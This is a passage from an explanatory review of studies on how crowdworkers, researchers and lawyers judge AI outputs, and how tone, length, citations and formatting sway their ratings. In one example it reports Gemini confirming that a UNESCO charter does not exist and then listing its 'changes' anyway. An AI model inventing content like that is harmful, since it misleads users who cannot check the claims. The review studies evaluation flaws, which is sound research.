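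The crowdworkers may have been drawing a sensible inference, since a confident tone can be a fair sign of knowledge among people. In this experiment, the confident tone came from an instruction and, by the researchers' count, went with more errors, but nobody told the crowdworkers that. The experiment also did not vary how hard the errors were to find, so it can't distinguish substitution from giving tone the same weight regardless of difficulty.

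Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). Separate groups judged tone and quality, as in the Tom W. study, but nobody had written these outputs to make the two conflict. Assertive answers might be better, as the sloe gin example suggests, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine which way the causation runs. The raters also defined quality for themselves, so preferring confident answers was not necessarily a mistake. The factuality ratings are stronger evidence because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on the rater's preferences.

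### When one judgment spills over into another

The earlier experiment, with 900 outputs, also included a test that did not involve tone. To check whether crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers included some pairs in which one response answered a different request. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention.

Crowdworkers correctly marked the response as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the other response. Both responses came from the same model, so on average they should have contained about the same number of false statements. The instructions also told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant response, which should fail only on relevance.

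Psychologists call this kind of spillover a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something affects judgments of its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers unconsciously form an early opinion of a response, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. If so, people asked whether the response was factually incorrect answered something closer to "is this a bad response?". That fits attribute substitution well, because the question had a fixed meaning and the instructions had ruled out the easier question.

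The factuality ratings may have been reasonable, because a response to the wrong request suggests that the model has malfunctioned, which gives a rater who can't check its claims some reason to trust them less. This explanation is weaker for self-contradiction, which a rater can check by reading the response.

The bad impression did not lower crowdworkers' ratings of mismatched responses for repetition, refusals or formatting, which are mostly easy to see. Factuality was also the criterion on which crowdworkers agreed least, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. If raters relied on their impressions wherever the answer was hard to find, that would fit the substitution account.

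The tone experiment does not fit that rule. Assertiveness had no significant effect on reports of self-contradiction, but it did affect reports of repetition, which should be easier to spot. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of assertive outputs, and the researchers found it in 10.5%. Without a style instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Either the difficulty of judging a criterion does not determine how much a rater's impression of the response affects that judgment, or the counts are too small to tell.

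The researchers also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall scores given by a separate group of raters. Refusals lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The raters may have cared less about factual errors, but they also could not have lowered a score for errors they didn't notice.

Crowdworkers who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. The list may have brought the content to mind before they judged quality, which would make substitution less likely. Or they may have wanted their overall score to agree with the boxes they had just ticked.

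### Major errors, short answers and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew where the errors were. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions that need no special expertise, each in 12 ways, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Some answers were correct. Others had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. The rest had no factual errors but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each type came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words.

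Comparing every type with every other, in both orders, took 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 crowdworkers in the United States with strong records on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer and could declare a tie. Another 20 people, called experts in the study, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

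The results are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each type of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points after every comparison. If R(A) and R(B) are the current ratings of two types, the expected result for A is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (actual result − E(A)), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Because the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, so a lead of about 174 Elo points equals a lead of one point in a reward model's score.

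| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, but half the length | 970 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 1,138 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |

According to these ratings, a correct answer would score 59% against one with several major errors when crowdworkers judge, and 83% when experts do. The answer with major errors would score 58% against a correct answer of half the length when crowdworkers judge, but 31% when experts do.

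Many of the major errors were easy to spot without research. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and the practice of "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. A rater who preferred this answer to sensible advice probably hadn't read it properly, rather than being misled by a hidden difference. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts was also barely better than chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

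The crowdworkers can't all have been clicking at random, because random clicks would have left every rating near 1,000. Halving the length of the correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. Among experts, the drops were 133 points for halving the length and 270 for the major errors. Carelessness weakens both effects together, so it can't explain why length mattered more than major errors to the crowdworkers.

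The crowdworkers therefore gave facts unusually little weight compared with length. On the substitution account, they should also have given length more weight than usual. The ratings show no sign of this, since shortening the correct answer lowered its rating by about as many points with both groups. The simplest reading is that crowdworkers mostly failed to check the content, so their usual preference for fuller answers decided more of the comparisons. Still, if some crowdworkers clicked at random, that could have hidden an increase in the weight others gave to length. The Elo ratings can't rule this out, because they combine all raters and opponents into one number.

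Length is also an imperfect cue in this experiment. An answer cut from 100 words to 50 usually says less, so someone who preferred the longer one may have been judging content. The effect of bad grammar is easier to interpret. Grammar mistakes lowered the correct answer's score by 76 points among crowdworkers, slightly more than major factual errors did, but by only 54 points among experts.

Wu and Aji conclude that the experts checked facts imperfectly, which seems fair. The experts penalised answers more as the errors grew more serious, but a single minor error, such as an invented name, lowered an answer's rating by only 25 points. With that gap, the correct answer would score just 54% against the flawed one. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison,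 and they may have missed small errors or thought them unimportant.

To stop raters from trading accuracy against other qualities, the researchers also asked separately which answer was more accurate, more helpful and better written. This improved GPT-4's judgments but not the crowdworkers'. Even on accuracy, the crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. Reasonable differences in taste can't easily explain such close scores, since the question asked only about accuracy. Length could not have misled anyone either, since the two types of answer were about equally long. Failure to check the answers explains this result without attribute substitution.

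### Programmers who ran the code

Raters can also miss errors when they do check. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. All the answers appeared in the same fonts and format. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had answered eight questions and got five wrong.

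The participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes each and rated 56 pairs in total, an average of a little over four minutes per pair. Each ran or tested part of at least one answer. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

They preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 35% of pairs, and that answer was wrong in 77% of those cases. This is only modestly above the roughly 63% expected from random choice, since five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, and it is based on only about 20 preferences. In general the participants judged fairly well, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21.

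The researchers observed that participants often missed errors when confirming them meant running code or reading long documentation. In interviews, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough and logical-looking explanations had made them believe an incorrect answer. Someone engaged in attribute substitution might say this, but so might a reasonable person fooled by a good explanation. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although the study found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. With so few participants, a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

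Kabir and colleagues did not vary style while keeping the content the same, so their study doesn't establish that style caused the mistakes. But laziness is a less complete explanation given their results, because participants had the tools to check the answers and used them, yet still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

### Apparent effort in newer models' answers

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge newer chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is not a replication of the 2023 experiments, and its evidence is much weaker. Three members of the research team rated single answers to 23 questions over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two other members then looked for patterns in the scores and comments. The team did not deliberately vary the length or tone of the answers, and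 the evaluators said the work was overwhelming.

The analysts concluded that the evaluators valued length and apparent effort more than accuracy. The evaluators also gave answers credit for the number of references they listed, and usually for including information the question had not asked for. One question asked which public health problem had stained the 2024 Olympic Games, and an evaluator objected that the answer named only one when there had been several.

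The evaluators also confused separate criteria. In the first round, the form named criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance, but in their comments on correctness the evaluators often discussed depth, bias or consistency instead. The second form replaced the names with plain questions, but some confusion remained. On a question about planning a journey, one evaluator gave the lowest score for relevance because the answer contained no actual timetable. Another made nearly the same complaint and gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

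Citing Kahneman, Oliveira and colleagues explain this pattern as overall intuitive judgments replacing finer distinctions. This comes closer to naming attribute substitution than the 2023 experiments do, but it is an interpretation of the comments that the study did not test. Confusion about what the criteria meant could produce the same pattern, especially when tired people fill in a long form.

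The third round used a simpler form that asked only about errors, and its questions referred to things that did not exist. One was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, taken from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, even though they were academics who knew the study was about errors in AI answers.

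## Citations that do not support the claim: general users and researchers

In Oliveira and colleagues' study, evaluators gave answers credit for long reference lists. Citations are a particularly good cue for testing attribute substitution because a reader can see one at a glance but may need several minutes to check whether the source supports the claim.

Suppose the long savings answer had linked its figure of $130,207 to a bank's page on compound interest. A rater would notice the link immediately, but would have to read the page to discover that its formula is for a single deposit and so doesn't support the figure. Supporting and irrelevant citations should affect votes differently if raters check sources, but should have much the same effect if raters go by the mere presence of a citation.

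### Votes from the general public

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these effects using 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks on a section of the Chatbot Arena website for AI models that search the web. Users ask their own question, see responses from two unnamed models, and then choose one, declare a tie or reject both. They can click on any citation but don't have to open one before voting.

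To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × feature difference

The feature difference might be how many more citations A has than B, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The researchers normalised the differences to put the features on a common scale. γ was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, so a normalised difference of 1 would raise an even chance of winning to about 55% for citations and 58% for length.

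The number of citations does not show whether they support the text, so the researchers examined a smaller sample more closely. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, 780 in all, and downloaded more than 20,000 web documents. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split each response into claims, pair each claim with its citation, and label the cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then included the number of pairs of each type in the regression.

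Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so either kind would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be responding to the mere presence of citations, though they describe their analysis as purely correlational.

There are reasons to be cautious about how close the two weights are. Longer responses make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, and the researchers do not mention controlling for length in this regression. Labelling errors would also make the weights look more alike by putting some supporting citations in the irrelevant group and vice versa. Some of the "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting the claim, such as when the page covered a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond its source, and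 a user might reasonably find those links useful. The result for contradicting citations is even harder to interpret, since an effect can fail to reach significance just because there are few cases.

Experiments provide better evidence that the citations themselves influence people. In an experiment with 4,927 participants, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of American adults. The questions included how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control affects crime. Participants who saw results with reference links trusted them more than those who saw results without links, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.

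In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Even random citations increased trust. Participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations, but they may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. Both experiments measured trust in answers, not choices between two responses, so they do not show how often a bad citation would change a vote.

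These results are as consistent with fixed weights and sensible inference as with substitution. Fixed weights would become less likely if citations counted for more when the content was harder to judge, and the Search Arena votes are weak evidence that they do. The number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It had no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as how to install software, where the user can test the instructions. But people may just want more sources for an analysis than for instructions. Miroyan and colleagues did not measure how hard the responses were to judge, so the comparison can't rule out fixed weights.

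### Votes from researchers

Scientists seem to treat citations differently. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. It had 20,832 votes by January 2026. The first voters were 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. The platform has since accepted votes from the wider scientific community.

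Zhao and colleagues used another AI model, o4-mini, to label the citations in 3,000 randomly chosen votes and then ran the same kind of regression.

| Feature | Weight among Search Arena users | Weight among SciArena researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Combined with irrelevant ones |
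| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Responses with more unsupported citations were less likely to win on SciArena, whereas responses with more irrelevant citations were more likely to win on Search Arena. The categories do not match exactly, because Zhao and colleagues merged irrelevant and contradicting citations for SciArena. The merged category could have a negative weight even if the researchers voting on SciArena disliked only contradictions and were indifferent to irrelevant sources.

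Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference. SciArena responses cite papers by author and year, so a researcher may recognise a paper and know what it found without opening it. In Kahneman's terms, expertise would make the target attribute more accessible, leaving less reason to substitute an easier one. Li and Aral found that reference links increased trust more among people with less education, which offers some indirect support, although having a college degree doesn't mean that someone knows the subject of the question.

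The platforms differ in formatting as well as in who votes. SciArena instructs its models to write plain text, and another AI model then removes any remaining formatting and makes the citation style consistent. Search Arena responses keep their headings and lists. If well-formatted responses also tend to have more citations, the regression could attribute some of the formatting's appeal to the citations.

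SciArena's shared retrieval system may matter more. It finds 30 relevant excerpts from papers and gives them to both models, so neither can win by finding better material. On Search Arena, each model does its own searching. A broad search may bring in irrelevant pages while also producing a more informative answer. Irrelevant citations would then be correlated with winning even if users ignored citations. When Perplexity's Sonar Pro model was set to retrieve more from the web, it cited more sources and its average win rate was 63.9%, compared with 57.6% at the standard setting. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for the overall strength of each version, but not for a search that went especially well on one question.

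SciArena and Search Arena users ask different kinds of questions too. About a third of SciArena's questions are requests to explain a scientific concept, and most of the rest are about the state of research, its open problems or its methods. Search Arena's users also ask for product recommendations, translations and humorous poems. A researcher reading a literature review has a practical reason to care whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, because they may want to cite that source themselves.

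A difference in scale could explain some of the table. Normalised weights depend on how much the responses vary, so one unit may represent a different number of words or citations on each platform. That could make all of SciArena's weights smaller, including the one for length, but it could not turn a positive weight into a negative one.

The SciArena votes are fairly reliable. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pair, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who repeated their own judgments after two weeks or more made the same choice 94% of the time, far above the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. But a steady preference for a certain style would also produce consistent votes. Expertise is narrow too. When three SciArena authors reviewed 150 votes from the wider community, they could not judge 17 because they did not know the subject.

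So expertise may well contribute to the difference, but the comparison between platforms doesn't establish this. A direct test would show the same pairs to researchers and general users. It could also compare researchers' votes inside and outside their own fields, which would keep the platform, formatting and retrieval the same.

### Fewer citations, but from more sources

A more detailed analysis of the SciArena votes complicates the picture. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons in which the researchers had a clear preference and both responses contained citations. They distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

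diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a response's citations that go to a particular source, and the sum runs over all its sources. A response that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of the four three times raises the number of citations from 4 to 12 but leaves the diversity at 2. A response that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3.

The votes came from 480 different pairings of 23 AI models, which creates a problem for an ordinary regression. Suppose a strong model also writes long responses. A regression that ignored who wrote what would credit length with that model's wins. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to deal with this:

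log-odds that A wins = β₁ × diversity + β₂ × number + β₃ × age + β₄ × length + β₅ × unique content + group adjustments

Each predictor is the difference between responses A and B, in standard deviations. Age is the average age of the cited papers, and unique content is the share of a response that does not overlap with the other one. The β weights are "fixed effects", which apply across all the votes. The group adjustments are "random effects" for particular AI models, pairings, subjects and types of question. Some raise or lower a response's starting chance of winning the vote, for example when it comes from a strong model. Others change a predictor's weight, so length can matter more in one subject than another.

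The method treats adjustments of each kind as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates the spread from the data. A group with few votes therefore gets only a small adjustment unless the votes are very one-sided. This helps because the average pairing has only about 26 votes, too few for a reliable separate estimate. As a check, the researchers ranked the AI models by their adjustments, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own.

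Hou and colleagues then converted the weights into changes in a response's chance of winning. They did the same for 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of scientific questions. The table gives the change in percentage points for each extra standard deviation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Predictor | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
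| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Unique content | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

In both datasets, researchers preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. With diversity held constant, extra citations are largely repeated references to the same sources, so the preference for fewer citations suggests that researchers dislike repetition, not that they want fewer sources. Adding a new source to a response usually increases both the diversity and the number of citations, so the two effects partly cancel out.

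This may be why Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive weight for the number of citations, since their regression had no measure of diversity. They also found a positive weight for length, while Hou and colleagues found no significant effect. Longer responses tend to contain more unique content, so Hou and colleagues, who included both in their analysis, may have attributed to content some of the effect that Zhao and colleagues attributed to length.

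On SciArena, there is little sign that researchers prefer a response just for being longer or having more citations. But they could prefer diverse citations without checking them, because a reader can see a variety of names without opening the papers. Hou and colleagues also tested four AI judges that had no access to the sources. On the SciArena comparisons, one extra standard deviation of diversity raised a response's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with the researchers. The human raters could consult the sources in both datasets, but Hou and colleagues did not analyze whether they did or whether the citations supported the claims.

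### Length in a small sample

In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) recruited 31 PhD-level annotators from eight fields, about half of them in natural language processing, and paid them $25 an hour. One extra standard deviation of response length was associated with a 21.4-point higher win rate, enough to raise an even chance to about 71%. This looks like strong evidence that experts rely on length, a surface cue.

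The confidence interval is well clear of zero, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke even with only 169 comparisons. The larger problem is separating length from other differences between the responses, because every comparison was between the same two AI models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them generally wrote longer answers that were also better, the analysis would attribute to length whatever made them better. The SciArena analysis could adjust for the strength of each of its 23 models. The researchers made no such adjustment for ResearchQA, where the only groups they accounted for were the eight fields.

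They also did not adjust for individual raters. If the annotators shared the work equally, each judged only five or six of these comparisons, so a few people with a strong taste for detail could have strongly influenced the result. The small sample also means that the lack of a significant effect for unique content is not evidence that the annotators ignored content. The confidence interval runs from −8.7 to 8.2, which easily includes the 4.2-point effect found on SciArena.

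The annotators' other task may have led them to value length more. They also rated how fully each answer covered a list of up to eight points, many taken from published survey articles, and longer answers have room for more of those points. An annotator who preferred the longer answer because it covered more of the list was judging its content, and had good reason to do so given the instructions.

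The annotators did notice some faults in the citations. ResearchQA answers have numbered citations and a reference list, and the two sometimes don't match, for example when a number in the text has no entry in the list. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower win rate. But a reader can spot a mismatch by comparing the text with the list, so this result is only weak evidence of whether the annotators would have noticed that a real paper did not support the claim.

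Unique content measures how much one response differs from the other, whether the difference is an important fact, a digression or a mistake. Hou and colleagues calculated it with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning. For each word in response A, BERTScore finds the most similar word in response B, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. A's unique content is one minus that average. Because this does not measure quality, the high figure for length and the near-zero figure for unique content do not prove that experts judged length instead of quality.

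In the savings pair, the closing paragraph on the power of compound interest would count as unique content although it doesn't help the user. The two dollar amounts might count as near matches, since both are sums of money in similar sentences, even though only one is correct. Holding unique content constant therefore does not hold accuracy or completeness constant, and either could account for some of the apparent effect of length. Separating the effect of length from theirs requires an experiment that varies length deliberately, as one with lawyers did.

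## Lawyers comparing legal work: length and expertise

The experiment with lawyers is part of *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the AI companies Snorkel AI and Harvey. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged AI outputs for 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief and preparing a checklist for a stock purchase. Such tasks have no answer key, so the researchers deliberately made the outputs differ in quality.

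Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every output. Its instructions for a task stayed the same except for a list of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" and generated 50 versions of each task at each level. They kept the differences between levels fairly small so that comparing outputs would not be trivial, and a lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic. When GPT-5.4 compared excellent outputs with good ones, it picked the excellent one 69 times out of 100.

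The lawyers alternated between two ways of judging. On one task, they compared the three outputs in pairs and had to pick a winner from each pair. On the next, they scored each output against a rubric, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks. In total, they made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 scores.

| Result | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
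| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Tasks that put good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks that put excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks that put excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The first row counts individual judgments, with a tie between rubric scores counted as half. The last three rows pool all the lawyers who judged a task. Pooling makes the pairwise choices look much more accurate than any one lawyer was. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task, and if each has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time. This is the favourable case of the jury theorem, and it depends on whatever influenced the lawyers' choices being a good guide to quality.

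Length may have influenced the lawyers' choices. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers chose the higher-level output in 66.9% of pairs, so they clearly did not always choose the longer one. But that rate could reflect an ability to recognize good legal work, a moderate preference for length, or both.

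The original choices don't show whether length influenced the lawyers. The lawyers picked the higher-level output 64.0% of the time when the two outputs differed by less than about 340 words, and 65.7% of the time when they differed by more than 960. Length might have had no influence, or the lawyers might have responded to which output was longer but not to how much longer it was.

### Making the worse output longer

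To find out, the researchers reversed which output was longer. They kept the excellent output from a pair and had Claude write a new version of the other one, with a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

where w_E is the number of words in the excellent output and w_B the number in the original good or intermediate one. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new version would need 3,000. The difference is still 1,000 words, but in the other direction. Claude received the same instructions as before, including the lower quality setting, plus a request for a certain number of words. The researchers accepted the first version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent output. If a version missed, they adjusted the request and tried again.

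Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs, each based on a pair they had already judged. The percentages show how often they chose the excellent output.

| Comparison | Pairs | When excellent was longer | When excellent was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

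The overall figure fell by 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). After the reversal, more than half the time, the lawyers chose the output that Claude had written to a lower standard. With only 12 lawyers, the figure could have ended up below 50% by chance, but the fall probably wasn't due to chance.

The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original advantage was associated with length:

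p_before = 0.5 + Q + L
p_after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else that favours the excellent output. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points. Adding them gives Q = (70.3 + 43.7)/2 − 50 = 7.0 points. The excellent output originally had an advantage of 20.3 points over an even chance, so length's share is 13.3/20.3, or about 66%. The confidence interval for this share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Under the model, lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57% of the time if the two had been equally long.

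This calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. The second assumption is doubtful, because an intermediate output typically had to triple in length, and Claude could fill the space with useful analysis or with padding. Suppose better analysis accounted for 10 points of the excellent output's fall. Then length would account for only 16.7 points, L would be about 8.3, and length's share would drop from 66% to 41%. If the new text was mostly padding, 66% would be an underestimate. Lawyers could have checked this by grading the new versions for substance, ideally without knowing why they were so long.

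The researchers also caution that length may be part of legal quality. Good legal work often deals with exceptions and details, which takes space, and completeness was one of the six qualities Claude was told to vary. A lawyer who preferred a longer output because it covered more issues was judging the target attribute, so the 66% does not measure how often lawyers mistook length for quality.

### Did length count for more on harder pairs?

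Attribute substitution predicts that length will influence raters more when the content is harder to judge. The two rows of the table allow a rough test, because excellent and good outputs were harder to tell apart than excellent and intermediate ones. Converting the percentages to log-odds and halving the change gives length a weight of about 0.39 on the harder pairs and 0.68 on the easier ones, which is the opposite of the prediction.

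But the easier pairs also differed more in length. At the typical ratios, the difference in word count was about 1.8 times as large as on the harder pairs, which is close to the ratio between the weights of length on the two kinds of pair. Lawyers could therefore have given each extra word roughly the same weight on both. If they noticed only which output was longer, the size of the difference doesn't matter, and length did count for less on the harder pairs. Neither interpretation supports substitution, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule it out. Substitution could also have raised the weight of length on both kinds of pair, since neither was really easy.

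The researchers say that pairwise choice may have been quick partly because lawyers relied on heuristics such as favouring the longer output. The comparison times suggest that lawyers skimmed. Pairs typically differed by about 600 words, and the longer output was usually 1.4 to 2 times as long as the shorter, which implies that many of the longer ones had 1,200 to 2,100 words. Reading one of these at 250 words a minute takes five to eight minutes. The median comparison took less than two minutes, although the instructions allowed up to 20. Each output appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer had often seen it already, but there was still little time for careful reading.

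Lawyers who skimmed did not necessarily choose by length, however. They chose the higher-level output in 64.9% of judgments that took less than the median time and in 70.8% of slower ones. The intended order was almost identical to the order of length, so if the quickest judgments had relied most on length, they should have followed the intended order most closely. Haste may instead have made the lawyers' choices more random.

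### Senior lawyers chose the longer output less often

Lawyers with more experience were less likely to follow the intended order. The table leaves out two lawyers who did not report their years of practice.

| Years of practice | Lawyers | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
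| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

It is hard to believe that lawyers get worse at recognising good legal work over their careers, as these figures suggest at face value. The output intended to be better was nearly always the longer one, so the figures also mean that the most senior lawyers chose the shorter output about 44% of the time, compared with about 25% for lawyers in their first seven years. Senior lawyers may have learned to value concise writing, or noticed weaknesses in the longer outputs that their juniors missed. They may also have paid less attention, which would move their choices towards 50% too. Only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of practice, so one or two unusual people could have shifted the figure considerably.

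A length reversal with a larger group of senior lawyers would help decide between these explanations if the test also included some pairs with an obvious legal error. The reversal should change their choices very little whether they were discounting length or choosing carelessly, but if they were choosing carelessly, they would also do badly on the pairs with an obvious error.

Legal responses may not have a single correct ranking. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) argues that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. The benchmark therefore ranks responses by the preferences of several lawyers. By that standard, a partner who likes a short memo and an associate who likes a thorough one can both be judging quality. But a preference for brevity can't excuse a missed deadline or a misquoted clause.

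### What expertise changes

Expertise might help raters see differences in content, make them more willing to look for those differences, or change which cues they trust. An expert could show one of these effects without the others.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of people who couldn't see the differences. In the part that varied length, 179 participants read AI answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The same answer might come with a long explanation, a short one, or just a statement of how sure the AI model was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they could submit their own answer after seeing the model's, and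 they did no better than the model.

Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. Length was uninformative in this experiment because the answer did not change, but nobody told the participants that. They could have been drawing a reasonable inference from past experience of good explanations. They also judged single answers, so the study does not show how often length would have changed a choice between two.

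A specialist should get more out of a long explanation, because it gives them more reasoning to check. The graduates who penalised major planted errors and the researchers who marked down unsupported citations seemed to notice content that general raters missed. Someone who knows how to value monthly deposits would find the error in the long savings answer more easily if it showed its steps, provided they read them.

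Experience seems to make some raters look more carefully. *Where Student Teachers Struggle* summarises earlier research which found that experienced essay raters gather more information before they decide, while novices concentrate on surface features such as grammar and are more prone to halo effects. The lawyers' two-minute comparisons suggest that experts don't always look this carefully. However, experts may be quick because they know where to look or because they trust their first impression, and we can't tell which from the time alone.

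The evidence that expertise changes the cues themselves is more surprising. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. Professional raters scored them from 0 to 5 using the rubric for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. The proficiency measure covered reading, listening, grades and self-assessed writing ability but included no separate writing test, so some of length's contribution may reflect writing skill.

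The researchers then gave 45 of the essays to 84 student teachers, each of whom rated nine using the same rubric. The nine covered every combination of low, medium and high quality with short, medium and long text. Quality was the score two professional raters had agreed on. With quality held constant, the student teachers gave short essays an average of 3.11 and long ones 2.70. The gap was largest for low-quality essays, which averaged 2.33 when short and 1.49 when long. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that trainee language teachers see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a longer text has room for more of them.

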